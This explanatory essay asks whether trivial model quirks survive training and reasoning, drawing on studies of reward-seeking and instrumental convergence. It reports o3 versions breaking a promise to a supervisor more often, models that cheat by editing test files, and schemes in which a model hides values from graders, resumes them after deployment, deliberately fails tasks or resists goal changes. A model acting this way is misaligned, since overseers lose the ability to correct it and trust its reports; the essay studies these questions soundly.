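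They then tested four successive versions of o3 from its capabilities training on 14 sets of coding tasks. The grader's influence over style grew between the earliest and latest versions, whether the grader was in conflict with users, OpenAI's leadership or European law. In conflicts that didn't involve the grader, the models' choices changed comparatively little. The increase in the grader's influence was clear on short Python exercises but less certain on some longer tasks.

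In another experiment, the documents put honesty in conflict with finishing the task. The models had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then needed that tool to complete their work. The table shows how often they broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

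Narrow training can also make a model respond to graders more broadly. Højmark and colleagues tested two models that had learned to cheat by editing test files when an outside group trained them on programming tasks. On short Python exercises, the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader's preferred way of building a list by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5 the figures were 15 and 2. Editing test files is unrelated to building lists, so these differences suggest that the models had learned something more general than one trick. The difference was much larger for gpt-oss-120b, which again suggests that transfer varies.

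The o3 results come from a single training run and mostly from short tasks. The fine-tuning might also have changed the models in unintended ways, but that would not easily explain why the effect grew between versions. No one varied the number of environments while holding the rest of the training constant, so the central prediction of *Physics of RL* remains untested. Højmark and colleagues also cite some evidence from another developer, Anthropic, which found that unspoken reasoning about graders increased during the training of Claude Fable 5. When Anthropic suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell.

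### Why a pure reward-seeker might still joke

The experiments with coding style show that a general motive can control even a trivial habit, such as which quotation marks a model uses. But the models changed their style because of what they believed the grader wanted, and the researchers needed thousands of documents to instil that belief. A reward-seeker that thinks its grader is indifferent can keep its old quotation marks, just as it can keep jokes that don't affect its reward.

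The toy model classifies attempts only by whether the model reasons about reward, so reward-seeking can reach 100% of attempts without changing how often they contain a joke.

Suppose instead that a reward-seeker is unsure whether its grader rewards or penalises jokes. It estimates a 10% chance that the grader deducts 0.01 for a joke and a 5% chance that the grader adds 0.01. The expected loss is 0.0005, which is so small that changing the behaviour might take thousands of policy-gradient updates. A model that wanted only reward would leave the joke out as soon as it made the calculation, even in a language that never came up in training. If it thought both chances were 10%, the expected loss would be zero and it could keep the joke.

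The model also has to recognise that a harmless habit might affect its score. Working out how a grader would score every such habit takes reasoning, which may itself lose reward under a length penalty. When the possible gain is 0.0005, checking may not be worthwhile, and training will do little to encourage it.

A reward-seeker can also be wrong about what its grader rewards. Mallen and Shlegeris note that an update may change what a model believes instead of what it wants. For example, a model that loses reward for refusing to hard-code an answer might conclude that developers wanted hard-coded answers. Similarly, if several responses containing jokes happened to score well, a reward-seeker could conclude that graders reward jokes. It would then joke on purpose wherever it expected a grade, in any language or project, until it found evidence to the contrary. Incidental reinforcement could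 thus spread a quirk further in a model with one general motive than in a model with many local ones.

Redwood Research expects real fitness-seekers to have other motives mixed in, and distinguishes two ways they might handle the possibility that they are in training. Some would always act as if they were in training, however strong the evidence against it. Others would give their other motives more weight as they became more confident that nobody was grading them. A coding model of the second kind might leave out its jokes throughout training because it expected graders to dislike them, then include them again in the birthday program.

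## What an agent's own reasoning keeps and discards

When a reward-seeker starts joking again because it thinks nobody is grading, its behaviour has changed through its own decision rather than a weight update. That decision depends on what the agent wants and what it would give up by joking. Instrumental convergence doesn't determine either, and one argument for it implies that an agent has a reason to protect its quirks.

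### What the original arguments derive

*Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) starts from the observation that most goals take resources, and that more resources usually make better outcomes possible. The chess robot could use money to buy chess books and hire tutors, and computing power to run its algorithms. It would want both early so that it could use them for longer. It would also want a more efficient search algorithm, because the effort of finding one is made once and the algorithm then helps in every game. Agents with quite different goals would want money, computing power and efficient algorithms for the same reasons.

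Bostrom points out that an agent has a reason to protect its final goals, because it is more likely to achieve them if it still has them in the future. In Omohundro's example, a chess robot would resist a programmer who tried to make it want to play checkers as well, because it would then play less chess.

Neither writer concludes that an agent should give up everything else. Omohundro comes closest, predicting that autonomous systems will try to make every joule, atom and moment count towards expected utility, which is the value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. But utility covers everything the agent wants, so if it likes jokes for their own sake, a moment spent on one counts too.

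Goal protection can also preserve joking. A robot that already enjoyed both games would resist losing its enjoyment of checkers, and a coding model that values joking for its own sake has the same kind of reason to resist losing its sense of humour. Bostrom limits the argument to final goals, because agents routinely revise their subgoals as they learn. A model that jokes only to hold reviewers' attention will stop once it discovers that they skip the comments.

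According to Bostrom, an agent might still change its final goals to make itself a more trustworthy partner, to satisfy people who care what it wants, or because it wants to become a different kind of agent. Omohundro and Bostrom both note that an agent may also delete part of its utility function, the scale on which it ranks outcomes, if storing that part takes more resources than it is likely to be worth. For example, an agent that never expects to see Fortran again might delete its fondness for jokes in Fortran. Omohundro thinks this situation is unlikely to arise, and such a small preference would take up little space.

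### The price of a joke

According to Omohundro, a rational agent divides its resources by a "resource balance principle". It moves them between uses until a little more of a resource would add the same expected utility in every use. If another hour of testing would add more than another hour of documentation, the agent should move time from documentation to testing. Joking also takes time, so the agent can compare it with the other uses.

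Suppose a joke takes 0.1 hour and the agent values it at 0.05. If every hour of work is worth 1, the joke displaces work worth 0.1, so the agent drops it. Suppose instead that h hours of work are worth √h in total, so each extra hour adds less than the one before. An extra hour is then worth about 1/(2√h), which is 0.05 when the agent has 100 hours available. The joke now displaces work worth only 0.005, so the agent keeps it.

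| Value of h hours of work | Hours available | Cost of one joke | If the agent values the joke at 0.05 | If it values the joke at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h | 100 | 0.1 | Drops it | Drops it |
| √h | 100 | 0.005 | Keeps it | Drops it |
| √h | 1 | 0.051 | Drops it | Drops it |

The agent likes the joke equally in all three rows of the fourth column. Its decision depends on what else it could do with six minutes.

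The balance also determines how many jokes the agent makes. Suppose the second joke is worth half as much as the first, the third a third as much, and so on. In the middle row, the agent gains 0.0056 from the ninth joke and loses 0.0050, but it would gain slightly less than it lost from the tenth, so it makes nine.

If an agent places no value on an act, it drops the act whenever doing so saves any time or other resources. If the act uses none, the agent is indifferent. But stopping can also use resources. If a worthless joke takes one second to write and checking each comment for jokes takes two, the agent does better to keep the habit.

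### When reasoning strips behaviour away

An agent with a single unbounded goal has the least room for anything else. If it wants only to make as many paperclips as possible, a joke is worth nothing to it, and there is always another paperclip to make. A modest goal does not guarantee more room. Bostrom imagines an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can keep checking that they meet the specification, and it may keep acquiring resources for further checks. The benefit of each check shrinks quickly, but the agent carries on as long as no other action has higher expected utility. If it also liked jokes even slightly, joking would soon have higher expected utility than another check.

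Scarcity can also remove behaviour that the agent values, as the last row of the table shows. A deadline or a small computing budget makes each remaining hour more valuable, so the agent may stop telling jokes even though it still likes them. It then has a reason to resume when time is plentiful.

An agent's reasoning can remove a habit only if the agent also notices the habit and can control it. Omohundro expects advanced systems to study their own designs and eventually rewrite them. Suppose the coding model could delete its joking habit with two hours' work, and each hour is worth 1. If it values jokes at zero, each joke wastes 0.1, so the deletion breaks even after 20 jokes. If it values each joke at 0.05, the deletion breaks even after 40. An agent that expects to write thousands of programs therefore has a much better reason to delete the habit than one that expects to write ten.

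The same reasoning can lead an agent to give up abilities. Bostrom mentions the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain. An agent with access to reliable advice might similarly decide that more intelligence was not worth the resources it would require.

Finally, the agent may disown a habit on reflection. It might learn that it came to like jokes because of a few lucky samples early in training, but that discovery alone gives it no reason to stop. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and reasoning from ends to means, which is compatible with very odd preferences. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain unless it falls on a Tuesday, and who could still be an excellent planner. To reject its humour, the coding model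 would need a conflicting preference, such as wanting to be a serious engineer or to have only values it would have chosen.

### How far the convergence goes

The usual argument for instrumental convergence is that an agent will pursue things because they would be useful to have. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow objects in *Instrumental Convergence?* that this ignores the drawbacks of pursuing them. Being a billionaire might help Gallow achieve many ends, but trying to become one would probably fail and would take time that Gallow values more. Similarly, an agent that wants only to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible would delay the milk by stopping to improve itself or gather resources.

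Gallow represents an agent's desires as a function that assigns a number to each way the world could be, then draws the function at random to see what can be said without knowing the agent's goals. In any choice between two acts with different expected consequences, such as joking and not joking, infinitely many desire functions favour each act. Convergence therefore has to be a claim about probabilities.

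Gallow finds that an agent with random desires is more likely than chance to choose acts that leave less to luck, preserve its present desires, or give it more choices later. Gallow does not find a bias towards survival, cognitive improvement, new technology or resources as such. The analysis therefore supports only one item on Bostrom's list, desire preservation, which is also the one that protects a quirk the agent values. Even this bias has exceptions. In Gallow's example, an agent wants only to press a certain button, but pressing it changes the agent's desires, so the agent can't get what it wants without accepting the change.

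Some defenders of the thesis reply that acquiring resources would have much smaller drawbacks for a superintelligence, a system far more capable than any human. Bostrom notes that once an agent has built one self-copying spacecraft, it can keep expanding with little further investment. Gallow answers that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so an assumption about drawbacks is also an assumption about the agent's desires. A defender could add that developers want systems that do research and run companies, and that those jobs need resources more often than a randomly chosen desire would. That seems right, but the argument then relies on which goals training produces as well as on the logic of choice.

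A formal result from 2022 is more favourable to convergence. Turner and Tadepalli illustrate it in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* with the video game Pac-Man. The player can go left and die at once, or go right and end up with either a cherry or an apple. An agent can assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes in six ways. Death ranks highest in two of them and a fruit in four, so most of the possible rankings favour staying alive.

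An agent can tend to stay alive and keep its options open even if it doesn't choose optimally. Turner and Tadepalli call a decision-maker retargetable if changing its settings, such as the goal it receives, can redirect its choice from one set of outcomes to another. If each setting that leads to the smaller set can be matched with n settings that lead to the larger set, with no setting matched twice, then at least n times as many settings favour the larger set. Staying alive and keeping options open usually give access to more outcomes, so retargetable agents tend to do both. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more capable learning methods will be more retargetable, since people want to direct them to many tasks.

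The same counting can favour jokes. If a comment can be blank, contain a pun or contain a limerick, four of the six possible rankings of these outcomes put a joke first. The theorem concerns the number of outcomes a choice allows, regardless of how useful they are.

Whether an agent tends to keep itself alive also depends on how it chooses. An agent that always picks death, whatever its settings, isn't retargetable, so the theorem doesn't cover it. Turner and Tadepalli give another example from the game Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player has five possible first moves. If every move except climbing down a ladder is fatal, an agent that ranks the moves themselves will die under most rankings, because four of the five moves kill it. But an agent that ranks the eventual outcomes will usually climb down, because more outcomes are reachable if it survives. Turner has since argued that every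 claim about convergence needs assumptions about an AI's psychology, meaning whatever affects how it chooses its next action.

Defenders sometimes reply that the danger lies in the task. If most plans that would achieve a very ambitious goal involve taking resources from people, an agent that achieves the goal will probably take them, whatever its psychology. Turner answers that this still leaves open which successful plans the agent considers and accepts. An honest agent could reject a plan that required lying and keep looking, even if it failed more often as a result. The agent's motives determine whether it accepts those extra failures, though the world determines how many there are. Defenders can answer that training rewards success and so tends to produce agents that won't accept them. This may be true, but it is a prediction about which agents training selects, not about how an agent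 reasons.

### Agents moved by virtues or rules

Someone who keeps promises as a matter of principle doesn't ask each time what keeping this one will achieve. A coding model might similarly have learned to do the things that produce good code, without searching for whatever action would make good code most likely. If it were shown that seizing a data centre would improve its chances of finishing a program, it might accept the argument and still keep writing the program instead of seizing the data centre.

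Such a model can still reason about means, such as which file to open or which test to run, but it doesn't check all its behaviour against one final goal. Its jokes could last because it never evaluates their purpose. They could also last because it treats good humour as part of being good company, which is a reason to joke even without a measurable benefit. If it followed a rule that professional code must be plain, it would stop joking without calculating whether the jokes did any harm.

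Defenders of convergence can accept that such agents are possible. They reply that planning backwards from a goal works extremely well, particularly on new and difficult problems that trained habits don't cover. An agent that never reasons this way may be too weak for the work its developers have in mind, and even if it is strong enough, someone else can build a more ruthless system that is stronger.

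The first part of this reply shows that a capable agent needs to plan within its work, but not that it must treat its entire life as a plan. The engineers who got people to the Moon reasoned backwards from that goal, but they presumably also did things that weren't part of the plan, such as telling jokes. The second part is about which systems win when several compete.

### Competition is selection again

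Competition can remove jokes from a population of agents without any agent deciding to stop joking. If firms with joking agents grow more slowly and eventually close, the surviving agents will be more serious on average, even if every joker valued its jokes to the end. This is selection, as in training, but the market does it and no algorithm updates any weights.

Small costs take a long time to matter. Suppose two agents start at the same size. One reinvests everything it earns and grows by 10% per round, while the other spends a thousandth of its earnings on jokes and grows by 9.99%. The second agent would take about 7,600 rounds to fall to half the size of the first. If it spent a tenth of its earnings on jokes, it would take about 76 rounds.

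*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, a 2026 essay, argues that competition favours agents that want intelligence and open options for their own sake. The essay accepts that a brilliant paperclip maximiser is possible, but argues that one probably wouldn't prevail, because maintaining a narrow goal takes continual effort. The agent has to keep the concept of a paperclip meaningful as its understanding of physics changes, go on wanting paperclips after learning that it acquired the goal by accident, and resist changes to itself that would make it more adaptable. A rival that directly values becoming more capable avoids this effort.

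The essay accepts that the paperclip agent can pursue science and computing power as means and do nearly as well, but argues that this arrangement is less likely to survive repeated self-modification and unexpected shocks. It doesn't estimate the size of this disadvantage. If the disadvantage is as small as the thrifty joker's, the contest could end long before it made a difference.

One agent might also win early and then suppress all competition. The essay concedes that this is possible and calls it "the real crux". It answers that holding power forever is itself a hard problem, so the winner would still need to become more intelligent. That may be true, but a winner with a comfortable lead could use a few resources on paperclips or jokes without risking its position.

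A commenter on the essay objected that intelligence doesn't always win, arguing that ants are very successful because they suit their surroundings, and that vast numbers of simple agents that copy and change themselves quickly might outcompete a few clever ones. The reply was that ants aren't competing with people for control of the future, and that people could alter the ants' environment faster than ants could adapt. Bostrom is also cautious about predicting behaviour among rivals of similar power. If others have already taken the accessible resources, trying to expand would be wasteful for a latecomer.

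The essay also claims that goals tend to broaden as intelligence grows, which suggests that quirks might not disappear. In humans, an urge to explore the next valley became an urge to map the radiation left over from the early universe. By the same reasoning, a fondness for jokes in code could develop into an interest in comedy.

### Guarding a goal against training

A model's reasoning and its training can also work against each other. If a model wants to keep a goal and expects training to change it, the model has a motive to behave as the grader wishes, hoping to preserve the goal. In *Scheming AIs*, Joe Carlsmith calls this the classic goal-guarding story. The story requires that the model care about what happens after the current training episode, that its compliance protect the goal, and that the goal later gain enough influence to make the wait worthwhile. A coding model that followed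 this strategy would leave out its jokes while graders were watching and resume them after deployment.

In an extreme version of this idea, which Carlsmith calls the crystallization hypothesis, the model's goals stop changing once it is trying to score well. Its skills would already be aimed at reward, so aiming them at anything else could only lower its score. Carlsmith doubts the hypothesis because goals may not be separate from skills.

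Carlsmith imagines an altruist whom a trillionaire invites to stack bricks in the desert for a million years, in return for billions of dollars to spend afterwards. Throughout, a machine adjusts the altruist's brain, making actions more likely to be repeated when the stacking goes better than expected and less likely when it goes worse. The altruist plans to stack as well as possible and emerge with the same values. But after a million years, the altruist might love a well-laid brick and be disgusted by a crooked one. If the habits of attention that make a good bricklayer are also part of a bricklayer's values, the machine can't improve the skill without changing the values.

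The goal may also drift to another that works equally well. If a model is playing along, wanting paperclips and wanting staples produce the same behaviour in training, so the reward doesn't preserve the paperclip goal. Similarly, a model that hides its fondness for puns might end up hiding a fondness for limericks. If it foresees this, hiding may seem pointless, and Carlsmith guesses that it would then not play along at all. It might still play along if it expected its goal to change only slightly, or to change more if it refused. An agent that wants paperclips would probably accept becoming one that wants blue paperclips, even though its successor would have to use some resources on paint.

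Guarding a goal from training takes effort too, because the model has to think about its training, work out that it should comply, and keep checking whether it is safe to stop. Carlsmith notes that a model without these thoughts might use the effort to earn more reward, in which case training would tend to remove the reasoning that was supposed to protect the goal.

While a model hides a value, that value goes unused, so it may weaken as training on other tasks reuses the weights behind it. In experiments on language models, some installed dispositions faded when later training did not target them, and others lasted. A model could therefore lose a value by hiding it for too long. Similarly, Carlsmith's animal rights activist, who takes a job on a factory farm to earn money for the cause, might become hardened to the animals there and still donate at the end.

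In principle, a model could instead make its performance depend on the goal. It might adopt a policy of checking whether it still had the goal of joking and deliberately failing its tasks if it didn't. Updates that weakened the goal would then lower its reward. Carlsmith thinks this would be hard for any model that isn't vastly superhuman, because training could remove the policy and the model would have to detect the tiny change that each update makes.

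### Would a personality survive superintelligence?

In 2026, AI safety researchers debated whether the personality of a present-day assistant would last if developers trained it into a superintelligence. The debate began from Anthropic's persona selection model. On this account, a language model learns during pretraining to simulate many characters, real and fictional, and the assistant users talk to is one of them. Later training mainly selects and refines that character.

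*I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* accepts the model for the sake of argument and concludes that it offers little protection. Today's assistant has a character that affects which actions it considers and chooses. For example, a friendly robot fetching coffee won't kick a baby out of its way. But the pretraining data contains no text by a real superintelligence, so a system that becomes one will have to extrapolate. It will face choices involving concepts that nobody has yet, and the post argues that we cannot say what a virtuous character from 2026 would think of them. The extrapolation will also come from reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics and programming, which is unlike the way people would choose to grow wiser. The post therefore argues that the resulting values will probably differ from those that people would reach.

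One commenter answered that people who enhanced their own intelligence would have no superintelligent examples to follow either. That comparison is fair only if the alternative is a specific method of enhancement with its own risks. Another commenter predicted that the motivations and psychological quirks strengthened by training would mostly persist. Developers alternate between training for capability and training for character, so the system never reaches a point where it must work out for the first time how a superintelligence behaves. If a pleasant assistant turned hostile after gaining power, the hostility would already have been present before then.

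Critics of this prediction have two replies, one for each process. The first is that reinforcement learning might erode the character before the system reflects on it. When training rewards reasoning that is better than any human's, it may strengthen new circuits and weaken those that imitate people. Penalties for mistakes could also reduce human traits such as distractibility, and a taste for jokes might disappear along with them.

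The other reply is that the system might reinterpret itself. Someone who helps others because God commands it may lose their faith and realise they cared about the people all along. They would go on helping, but might abandon other things their religion required. A superintelligence could similarly decide that it had never been the character it was trained to play, and keep only the parts of that character that still mattered to it.

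*Taking the Training Wheels Off*, another post from 2026, prompted a similar exchange about Atticus Finch, the principled lawyer in *To Kill a Mockingbird*. A commenter agreed that Finch might make a bad god, but suggested extrapolating his values and way of reasoning instead of his actions. Developers might also use a persona to instil traits that would help with any good final goal, such as coherence and a readiness to correct oneself. The author remained pessimistic about extrapolating from good people in the long term. A system's readiness to correct itself would also not protect every part of its personality. It might examine its own jokes and remove them, or find that it still liked them.
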